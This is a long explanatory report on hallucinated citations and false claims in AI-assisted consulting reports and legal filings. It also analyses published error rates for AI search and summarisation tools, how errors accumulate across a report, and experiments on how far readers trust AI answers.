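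GPTZero also runs reports through its detector of AI-written text, a separate product that gives weaker evidence. The detector gave an 84% chance that AI had written all of *Transforming Governance*, and 100% once it left out the references and other end matter. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested several such detectors, including GPTZero's, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The commercial ones did much better than the free ones, which misclassified up to 78% of human writing as AI-generated. Reviewers don't need these scores, because they have to remove a false reference whether a person or an AI produced it.

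### Checking one false claim

GPTZero also listed nine factual claims in the Accenture report as wrong or unsupported. One, on page 16, was that Ghana ranked 47th and Uganda 74th in the 2023 edition of an index of how ready governments are to use AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes this index every year, so a reviewer who checked only that the source existed would have approved the sentence.

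Martinescu, Grau, Hankins and colleagues' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) ranks Ghana 141st of 193 countries, with 32.58 points out of 100, and Uganda 132nd, with 33.44. Accenture had therefore placed Ghana 94 places too high and Uganda 58 places too high. It also showed Ghana well ahead of Uganda, when Uganda was slightly ahead.

The reviewer could then check whether the numbers come from elsewhere in the same document. Countries also receive separate scores for government, technology and data, but Ghana would not come 47th or Uganda 74th on any of them. A ranking within Africa cannot explain Uganda's 74th place, because the continent has only 54 countries. Nobody misread an adjacent row either, since the countries in 47th and 74th place are Türkiye and Brunei, dozens of rows above Ghana and Uganda. The figures might come from another year's edition, but Ghana would then have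 had to move 94 places.

The claim is false, but the cause is unknown. An AI model could have generated two plausible ranks without using the table, or a tired author could have got them wrong by working from bad notes. Whatever the cause, checking the claim takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of Africa or AI.

### What the firms said

An Accenture spokesperson said that a review had traced the errors to human mistakes and that there was no evidence AI had hallucinated them. This may be true, and GPTZero doesn't claim to have disproved it. But none of the coverage suggests that Accenture has published the review, and it is hard to see how ordinary carelessness would lead an author to cite a journal that two databases don't list. Even if Accenture is right, its explanation should not reassure clients much, because its checks would have missed 15 bad sources in a report written by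 people.

EY withdrew its report and said it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication", according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. It also said that the study had no connection to client projects and that the whole organisation was committed to using AI responsibly. EY almost certainly knew of the risk, since Shoeibi and colleagues, who wrote the guidance on hallucination described in the first section, work there. PwC said that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". New citations would do little to fix the passage about Citizen Pulse, which needs evidence that somebody uses the framework.

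Neither PwC nor EY said whether anyone had opened the sources before publication, at least in the statements that The Irish Times and The Indian Express printed. A rule that staff must check AI output is hard to enforce, partly because a finished report looks the same whether or not anyone checked it. To find out, a manager has to ask for a record of the checks, such as a list of the sources with the passage that supports each claim. Without one, the manager has to take the reviewer's word that the checks were done.

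Adding reviewers does not necessarily help catch invented sources. Fortune reports that three or more reviewers missed each of the hallucinated citations found in papers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference mentioned in the first section. The reviewers were experts, but conferences mainly ask them to judge whether the research is sound and new. Each could reasonably have assumed that the authors had read the works they cited.

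### Errors that never become public

Outsiders discovered the errors in all the consulting reports that Dagens PS lists. Dagens PS notes that a table of known cases doesn't show how many errors firms stop in time. Newspapers don't report on an invented source if a firm finds and deletes it before the report is published.

Consulting firms do some internal checking. *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, by Rossignol and Luo, describes an MIT student project for McKinsey, which wanted to combine human review with automatic detection of hallucinations before reports went out. If such a system works, the public will see only the errors it misses.

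The audits also cannot show how common bad reports are, because GPTZero scans many reports, writes up the ones with problems, and does not publish the number that passed. Medical publishing has better figures because researchers there have searched papers in bulk. Raconteur cites a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers, or about one in 176, after a twelvefold rise since 2023. Nobody has published a comparable count for consulting reports.

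There is also a bias in the other direction, because outsiders can audit only what a firm publishes, and most work for clients stays confidential. The reports by EY, KPMG and PwC were free publications meant to attract business, which the firms may well check less carefully than paid work. But Deloitte's paid reports for the Australian and Newfoundland governments also had invented sources. In both cases the public found out because a government published the report. A private company that received a similar report might never notice the invented sources, or might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

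### How false claims spread

GPTZero traced the nonexistent McKinsey report in EY's list of sources to a blog post published about six months earlier on Financial IT, a small British site about financial technology. The post cites the report under the same title and makes nearly the same claim, that more than $200 billion in loyalty points sit idle each year. EY or its software seems to have copied the reference without looking for the report.

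Once the figure was in EY's report, a reader who doubted a blog might well accept it. Anyone who cited EY would be citing a real document that contained the figure, so their claim would be supported by the definition in the first section, even though there was still no evidence for it. A reviewer who finds a statistic in a consulting report should therefore look for where the consultants got it. This can take a long time. For example, the same report attributes the figure that 72% of loyalty schemes have had theft or fraud to one company on page 6 and to another on page 11, and the original source seems to be a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos.

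GPTZero found that more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried a *Canberra Times* article that referred to the EY report. Several trade publications and a large Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and some of them repeated its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG attributed the figure to its own research, but its survey of chief executives from the same month gives 71% for what looks like the same question. The two surveys may differ in a way that KPMG did not explain.

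AI answers can also pass on such claims. When GPTZero asked about the average time to detect loyalty fraud, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all cited the EY report. GPTZero got similar results with claims from the KPMG and PwC reports. These examples don't show how often this happens, because GPTZero chose the questions and the programs probably had few other pages to draw on for such a narrow subject. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the results "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder. The term is slightly misleading, because the programs may be reporting their source correctly.

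Copies of a report remain in circulation after the firm withdraws it. Newspaper articles about it stay online, and people who saved the file are unlikely to hear that anything was wrong with it. Deleting the report may also make checking harder for a while, because a reviewer who follows the old link cannot tell whether the firm moved the report or withdrew it.

### Court filings

A lawyer who skips the check may break the law, whereas a consultant breaks a company policy. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that, as far as they can tell after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. Bankruptcy courts have a nearly identical rule. The signature makes a named person responsible for the check, which most company policies do not do.

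Lawyers still file documents that they have not checked. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, apologised to a court in the city for a filing that repeatedly misquoted the US bankruptcy code and cited cases incorrectly, The Indian Express reports. The law firm blamed failures to follow its own AI policies, according to DevelopmentCorporate, an advisory firm's blog and not a strong source. Lack of money was presumably not the reason, since Sullivan & Cromwell charges up to $3,000 an hour, according to *埃森哲报告被曝存在虚假引用案例，公司否认系 AI 幻觉所致*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The same article reports that Pinsent Masons, one of the largest British law firms, admitted that papers it had submitted to the High Court in London contained AI hallucinations.

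In several earlier cases, the signing lawyer had relied on someone else's work. The first to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which one New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm US$5,000. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), an English solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done using AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred him to his professional regulator.

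In the California case *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who put the material into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked up the decisions it cited. He ordered the firms to pay US$31,100.

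*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama case, is the clearest example of a firm whose AI policy did not ensure that citations were checked. The law firm Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use, but a partner added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. The judge removed three of the client's lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, because she thought it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

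Fines in these cases have been small compared with large firms' earnings, and the publicity probably hurts the firms more. Courts elsewhere have cut lawyers' fees instead. Dagens PS reports that in January 2026 the district court in Eskilstuna cut a Swedish lawyer's fee over invented sources.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, maintains a public database of decisions in which courts have dealt with hallucinated material. It leaves out filings that lawyers corrected before a judge ruled on them and filings whose errors nobody noticed. Known court cases are still probably a better guide to the true number than known consulting cases, because opposing lawyers gain by looking up every citation and the judge may also check them before ruling. Readers of a free report on loyalty schemes have no such reason to check its sources.

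### The European Union's disclosure rule

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter a text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. There is a separate exception for criminal investigations. The rule applies from 2 August 2026, and breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

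Much of what companies write with AI falls outside this rule, because minutes, internal digests and confidential reports for clients are not published to inform the public. A government's published review of its welfare system would probably count as a matter of public interest, but a brochure on air miles might not.

The exception gives publishers a reason to have a person look at the text, since most firms would rather not print "generated by AI" on a report they hope will win clients. But the article sets no standard for how thorough the review must be and contains nothing about opening the sources, so a publisher might argue that proofreading is enough. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether it is. They will at least need to know what was done to the particular text, because the exception requires that the text has undergone review. A company policy that staff should review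 such texts would not meet that condition by itself.

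## How often machine summaries are wrong

Researchers measure error rates by giving an AI system a fixed set of questions or documents and scoring every output. GPTZero's audits of consulting reports do not provide such a rate. The rates researchers published in 2025 and 2026 range from about 3% to 76%. Some of that spread reflects differences between systems, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted as an error and whether they counted claims, answers or whole summaries.

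### Three rates that people confuse

Suppose the imaginary hospital from the first section has a program summarise its survey of nurses in ten claims, each with a page reference. One claim is false, and the cited page does not support it. Two others are true, but the cited pages do not support them either. So 10% of the claims are false and 30% are unsupported.

The summary also leaves out that only 412 of the 1,870 nurses answered. If a manager needed five facts from the survey and this was one of them, the summary omitted 20% of what mattered. This omission rate can't meaningfully be added to the other rates, because it is a share of the facts the manager needed from the survey, while the others are shares of what the summary contains. A program can lower its rate of false claims by writing less, but this usually makes omissions worse.

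Distortions are harder to classify. "31% of nurses might leave" misleads readers who think it refers to all 1,870 nurses, but a lenient scorer might accept it because the figure is in the survey. Some researchers would count it as inaccurate, and others as lacking context.

The error rate also depends on whether researchers count false claims or summaries with at least one error. If a hundred summaries each contain ten claims, one of which is false, the error rate is 10% per claim and 100% per summary.

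### Google's AI Overviews

In 2024 Google began putting a machine-written answer, an AI Overview, at the top of many search results pages. The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports an audit that the newspaper requested from Oumi, an AI company. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the model Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3.

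Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. It then downloaded the cited pages and picked out the passages the links pointed to. One language model, GPT-5, compared the overview with the known answer. Another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence of the overview.

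According to The New York Times, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the two gives the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

October 2025: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

February 2026: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

So the overviews became more accurate and, at the same time, harder to verify from their own links.

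This calculation mixes two samples, though. Oumi could compare support across the two rounds for only 158 questions, and Webb's figures show that 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews, including the incorrect ones. Taken as shares of the correct overviews alone, they would be about 42% and 60%. The overall result hardly changes:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all searches | 85% | 91% |
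| Correct, 158 matched questions | 89% | 94% |
| Correct and fully supported, 158 matched questions | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim, 158 matched questions | 37% | 56% |

With so few questions, the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but chance would not easily produce a fall of 14 points. In the February round, Oumi also judged support for a larger sample of 1,609 overviews, of which 91% were correct and 39% were both correct and fully supported. The overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited passages supported 67% of the claims. These rates are easily confused. Oumi's headline calls 50% of overviews untrustworthy, but 61% were untrustworthy by Webb's definition, which requires a trustworthy overview to be both correct and fully supported.

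The audit checked only whether each overview answered the question correctly, not whether its other claims were true. For example, Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for a man named Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. The audit would count this overview as accurate, so 91% probably overstates how many overviews were free of false claims.

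An AI overview can also be wrong when its source is right. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism site but named the wrong river, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A reviewer who checked only that the link was relevant would have approved both answers.

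### How far to trust the audit

HallOumi is an AI system judging the output of another AI system, so Oumi had a person check some of its judgements. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi raised no false positives and had a false negative rate of about 3%. Twenty-five overviews contain perhaps 75 claims, which is enough to rule out a very bad judge but not one that errs a few percent of the time. An error rate of a few percent could not explain why a third of the claims lacked support. Webb names the other judge as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

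A bigger problem is that Oumi checked the claims against linked passages rather than whole pages. It kept only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages that its program could find, and it gave the judge those passages with the page's title and address. A claim could therefore count as unsupported even if the evidence was elsewhere on the same page. Webb concedes that Google's system may use text outside the passages it links to. Someone who read the whole pages would probably find support for more than 67% of the claims, though it would take longer.

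Google told The New York Times that the audit had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers a corrected version of SimpleQA with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions, so errors in the answer key probably matter little. Google's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger, because, as The Decoder points out, OpenAI picked questions that at least one AI model had failed and intended them for models without internet access. Google's overviews are therefore probably right more than 91% of the time on everyday questions.

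Neither objection much weakens the finding about the links. HallOumi++ compared the overviews with the cited passages without using the answer key, so errors in the key could not make a claim look unsupported. Obscure questions may have worse sources, which would raise the rate of unsupported claims somewhat.

The New York Times also estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate starts from more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and assumes that 9% of them produce a wrong overview. But many searches produce no overview. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, cites an expert estimate that Google answers about 20% of queries with an overview. That would cut the total to about 10 million wrong answers an hour, though this figure still uses the 9% error rate, which is for unusually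 hard questions.

Oumi has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate of unsupported claims. It sells a platform on which customers can build their own AI models, including claim checkers like HallOumi, and Webb's article offers readers free credits to try the platform. That is a reason to have someone else repeat the audit, although Oumi also published the rise in accuracy, which favours Google.

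### Answers about the news

In the largest test of AI assistants' answers to news questions, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and reported the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

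The task resembles the compiling of a news digest, because the assistants had to find several articles and condense them. Journalists rated a problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a problem of some size. The counts for each assistant show how little one kind of error reveals about another:

| Assistant | Wrong facts | Sourcing problems | Missing context | Any significant problem |
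|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 17% | 31% | 14% | 45% |

Gemini had the fewest answers with wrong facts and by far the most with bad sourcing. Copilot's sourcing was among the best, but nearly a quarter of its answers lacked context that a reader needed. An organisation that chose a tool by looking at only one of these columns could easily pick the wrong one for its purpose. (The EBU's own headline figure for accuracy is 20%, because it includes misquotations.)

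Many of the errors were small changes in wording that a proofreader could not notice. Gemini wrote that it would become illegal in Britain to buy disposable vapes, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. ChatGPT reported that a French politician lacked "experience" where the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Perplexity changed the wording of a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" but kept the quotation marks.

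The rate of significant problems also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 47% for answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 9% for answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A digest about developing events will therefore need more checking than one about settled facts.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and, in the same report, ask governments to consider regulation. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one over another, but not from judging all four too harshly. However, the true rate could also be higher than 45%, because reviewers do miss errors. Project teams rechecked the significant problems that journalists had reported, but the published method describes no equivalent search for problems the journalists had missed.

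The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the rounds. The comparison is rough because the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which should have improved the results. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, which should have had the opposite effect.

### Newer tests of AI answers

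The EBU study tested assistants that are now old, such as ChatGPT running GPT-4o, but the broadcasters were still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska writes that a Polish readership research body repeated the study in Polish and presented similar results in January 2026.

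Three other groups tested newer systems in 2026 on questions about elections and public affairs. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI search and chat products on real questions from voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 5.1% of the answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. More than half of the faulty answers were misleading but had no clear error. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate.

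Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found a factual error in almost 40% of answers about the same elections, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). That is nearly eight times the nonprofit's figure. The news agency that reported the result did not say how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers, so readers of the report cannot tell whether the questions were harder or the scoring stricter. The nonprofit's figure deserves more weight until Forum AI's method is available. Its weakness is that the researchers reached Claude partly through a programming interface, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, told NPR that some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit says an internal comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results.

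The British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right but sometimes changed from day to day. Gemini once answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Both inputs have a source, but the result appears in neither source, so a reviewer can catch this error only by repeating the calculation.

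### Summaries of supplied documents

Much office summarising is easier than answering questions about the news, because somebody gives the program the document. The best-known test of summarising a supplied document is the Hallucination Leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives each model about 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some at least as long as a short book chapter. The model has to summarise each article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only what the article contains. A program then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

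When Vectara introduced this version of the test in late 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Later versions were only a little better. In March 2026, Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post and a weak source, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6%.

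Surprisingly, stronger models do worse, possibly because models built to reason add their own conclusions, which the instructions forbid. Some of those conclusions may be true and even useful, but the source text doesn't support them. An organisation that wants a faithful summary of a contract might therefore do better with a smaller, cheaper model than with the one that scores highest on hard problems. Vectara also found higher error rates for longer and more technical articles, so the average may understate the error rate of a program that summarises engineering manuals.

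The automatic judge is again the weak point. Vectara scores the models with its own product, and its announcement doesn't give that product's error rate. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge* instead gives its judge examples that people have already marked. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for an older Qwen model, so many 2025 models are also above 10% under a different scoring method.

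AI judges can still be wrong often enough to matter. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several of them with a person who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' ratings. The best judge disagreed with the person on 10 to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst on up to 29%. Some of these disagreements may be the person's mistakes, but a low error rate is hard to measure with a judge that makes more mistakes than the program it is judging. If a judge misclassifies 10% of sentences, supported and unsupported alike, and 3% are really unsupported, it will flag 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1, or 12.4%, of the sentences, and more than three quarters of those will be supported.

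In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which concerns clinical trials, one human annotator read 51 pairs of summaries and rated six kinds of faithfulness from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the worst average, 1.55, while selective reporting averaged 2.71. *Faithful by Design* interprets the second score as a tendency to present results favourably, but 2.71 is close to full marks, so the tendency must be slight. With only one annotator, it is impossible to tell how much the scores depend on that person's standards.

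Vectara's rate ignores omissions. A model that reduced a 40-page contract to one accurate sentence would get a perfect score, even if it left out the termination clause. To score omissions, someone has to decide which points in the document matter, and this depends on the reader. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes looking for omissions by starting from the source, as a human reviewer has to.

These tests also do not show whether people would do better. Neither Oumi nor Vectara gave the same task to human writers, and the EBU did not ask journalists to answer its 30 questions under similar conditions. The Decoder makes this complaint about the Google audit, since websites contain errors too. A summary tool that adds something unsupported to one document in ten may be worse than a careful employee with plenty of time but better than a tired one in a hurry. The error rates are therefore more useful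 for deciding how much to check than whether to replace people.

### Citations in research reports

A long research report combines the risks of both tasks, because the program has to find its sources and then represent them accurately. As the first section mentioned, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 3 to 13% of web addresses were invented. In a report with 60 links, about two to eight would lead nowhere. Checking software can find these quickly.

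Claims that a real source does not support are probably more common. If a report with 60 cited claims did as badly as Google's overviews in February 2026, about 20 of them would lack full support in the cited passage. A research product may do considerably better, because it reads more of each page and spends far longer on it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and called all of them bad at citing news. An organisation that only counts broken links therefore knows little about how reliable its reports are.

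### From errors per claim to errors per report

Readers act on whole reports, so even a small error rate per claim can be a serious problem. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − p of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all n claims are right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

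P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a report with 60 claims and an error rate of 2% per claim has about a 70% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Cutting the error rate to a quarter of that, 0.5%, still leaves a 26% chance.

| Claims in the report | 0.5% wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 60 | 26% | 70% | 95% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

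If a firm wants 95 out of every 100 reports with 60 claims each to be free of errors, no more than about one claim in 1,200 can be wrong.

The rate in the formula must be per claim, but most published rates, including Vectara's, are per answer or per summary. If a model adds something unsupported to 10.4% of its summaries, and a typical summary has ten claims, about 1.1% of its claims are unsupported. A report with 60 claims would then have about a 48% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Putting 10.4% straight into the formula would give 99.9%, which is far too high.

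Errors are rarely independent. A program that misreads one table may get four figures wrong at once, and Zhan and colleagues found that research systems build later steps on earlier false findings. Suppose the 60 claims form 15 groups of four, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. Each group has a 2% chance of being wrong, so the error rate per claim is still 2%. The chance of at least one error in the report falls from 70% to 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The average stays at 1.2 errors per report, but the errors fall in fewer reports, each with at least four.

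The published counts suggest that real errors cluster in the same answers. In the EBU study, journalists assessed 678 ChatGPT answers on six questions about accuracy, sourcing, quotations, opinion, editorialising and context, and gave 459 ratings of "significant". If these ratings had fallen independently, about 52% of the answers would have received at least one, but only 36% did. The journalists may have marked a single mistake under several headings, which would account for part of the difference.

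Google's overviews show a similar pattern. The correct ones made about three claims each, and the cited passages supported about 68% of those claims. If errors were independent, roughly 32% of these overviews would have been fully supported, but Oumi found that 43% were. Differences in length could explain some of this gap, because a very short overview has fewer claims that could be unsupported.

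Clustering makes spot checks more effective on the reports with the most errors. If one claim in 60 is wrong, a reviewer who checks six at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 35%. A reviewer who finds an error should then check every other claim from the same table, source or research step, because those are the most likely to be wrong too. However, six correct claims from one source are weak evidence about claims from another.

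## Trust in AI answers and trust in search results

A search results page and an AI answer can draw on the same websites, but they give readers different starting points for checking information. Suppose a manager at the imaginary hospital wants to know why nurses leave. A results page might list a trade union's survey, a government statistics page and a newspaper article. The manager sees who published each one before reading it, may notice that two disagree, and has to open at least one to learn much.

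An AI answer might include the sentence "Nurses leave mainly because of pay and workload." To check it, a manager has to find which source covers pay, which covers workload, and whether any of them supports "mainly". Links make this easier, but the passages cited in Google's AI Overviews often don't fully support the text.

Searching has its own risks, because the reader may choose poor results. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which people who searched online about a false or misleading news article became 18 to 22% more likely to rate it as true.

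### AI summaries on search pages

AI answers and search results now often appear on the same page. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real queries through Google in each of seven countries in late 2024 and recorded when an AI Overview appeared. The wording of the query mattered most. Google added an overview to 49% of questions, 16% of statements and 4% of searches for a particular website. The subject also mattered, as overviews appeared for 51% of health queries but only 5% of shopping queries. The query "why do nurses leave" is therefore more likely to return an AI answer than "nurse turnover statistics". Two thirds of the queries were questions, so overviews probably appeared more often in this study than they do in everyday searching.

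News is partly an exception, because Google leaves AI overviews out of searches for the latest news and shows a row of articles instead, but adds overviews to searches for the background to a story, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Many chatbots, in turn, now search the web and add links to their answers. Some people who tell pollsters that they trust "search engines" may therefore be thinking of text that a language model wrote.

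### The same text with two labels

Li and Aral, of MIT, tested whether people trust information less when they believe AI produced it. In January 2024 they put nine queries to Google's AI search, then still experimental, and saved the answers. Five of the queries were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were ordinary searches about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines and climate change. In March and April, 4,927 American adults rated all nine answers in random order. Li and Aral had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

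They randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group of 814 saw the plain answers without links and read that AI had created them. Another group of 842 saw the same words in the layout of Google's "featured snippet", a box that normally quotes one website, and read that AI had not created them. The other four groups saw the AI answers with one addition each: links, coloured marks for uncertainty, a figure for how many users found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

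Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the subject.

The table compares each group with the one that saw plain AI answers. The figure in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect on anyone.

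| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 7) | Willingness to share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as a search result | +0.04 (0.27) | +0.14 (0.02) |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 (0.03) | +0.12 (0.04) |
| AI answer with uncertainty marks | −0.16 (under 0.01) | −0.18 (under 0.01) |
| AI answer with other users' ratings | +0.02 (0.64) | +0.02 (0.68) |
| AI answer with an explanation of AI search | −0.01 (0.77) | +0.01 (0.85) |

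Li and Aral write in their abstract that people trust AI search less than traditional search. The difference is tiny, about as much as if one participant in five had raised one of the five ratings by a single point, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the test. Their main analysis treats 44,343 ratings as independent, although each participant gave nine, and someone who rates one answer generously will probably rate the others generously too. In a second test, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the participants among the groups 500 times. A gap in trust this large appeared in 27% of the shuffles, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap in willingness to share is larger and statistically significant in both tests. People may therefore be slightly more reluctant to share an answer that they know AI wrote, even if they believe it about as much as a traditional search result.

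The experiment also leaves open whether people trust a list of separate sources more than one composed answer. The comparison group read the same merged text in a different box rather than a list of search results, so the comparison isolates the effect of the label.

Li and Aral's sample was less representative of the American population than they say. Only 9% of the participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults, and 58% of the participants leaned towards the Democrats.

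### Links, faulty links and warnings

Adding links raised trust by about twice as much as removing the AI label did. The test with faulty links suggests that most readers gave this extra trust without using the links. Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, replacing one link with a broken link in five of them and with a link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for answers with a faulty link, a difference that chance could easily produce, and neither kind of fault had a clear effect.

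Participants who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page, on average, than those without. That is too short to read a source, although a few people may have spent much longer while most spent no extra time. Some may have opened a link that worked, since each altered answer had only one faulty link. Participants generally spent the most time on their first page. Li and Aral also checked whether people who had a faulty link there trusted that answer or later ones less, and found no clear sign that they did.

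Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology. People with degrees, technology workers and frequent users of AI already trusted the plain AI answers more than others did. An organisation's most experienced AI users may therefore not be the most suspicious of AI answers.

The coloured marks had the largest effect in the table. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some pages had both colours and others only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower on the orange-only pages. Li and Aral write that both versions reduced trust, but if the two appeared about equally often, nearly all of the average fall of 0.16 points came from the orange-only pages.

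Lower trust was a sensible response to the orange marks, because Li and Aral put them on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. But participants in this group spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw plain answers, and less still when all the marks were orange. They seem to have believed the text less and moved on. They had no links to open, so the experiment can't show whether a warning beside a link would have led them to check.

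The invented ratings also affected trust. Some participants read that 65 to 95% of users had found such answers helpful, and others read that 5 to 35% had. The numbers were random, but trust was 0.21 points lower with the low ones, about five times the effect of the AI label. The table shows almost no effect because it averages the two versions, which cancelled each other out.

Two of Google's answers contained errors before Li and Aral changed anything. The answer on fighting inflation included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A reader could have spotted the error from the link's title. The answer on vaccines recommended a booster only for people aged 19 to 26, although the cited article gave a much wider age range.

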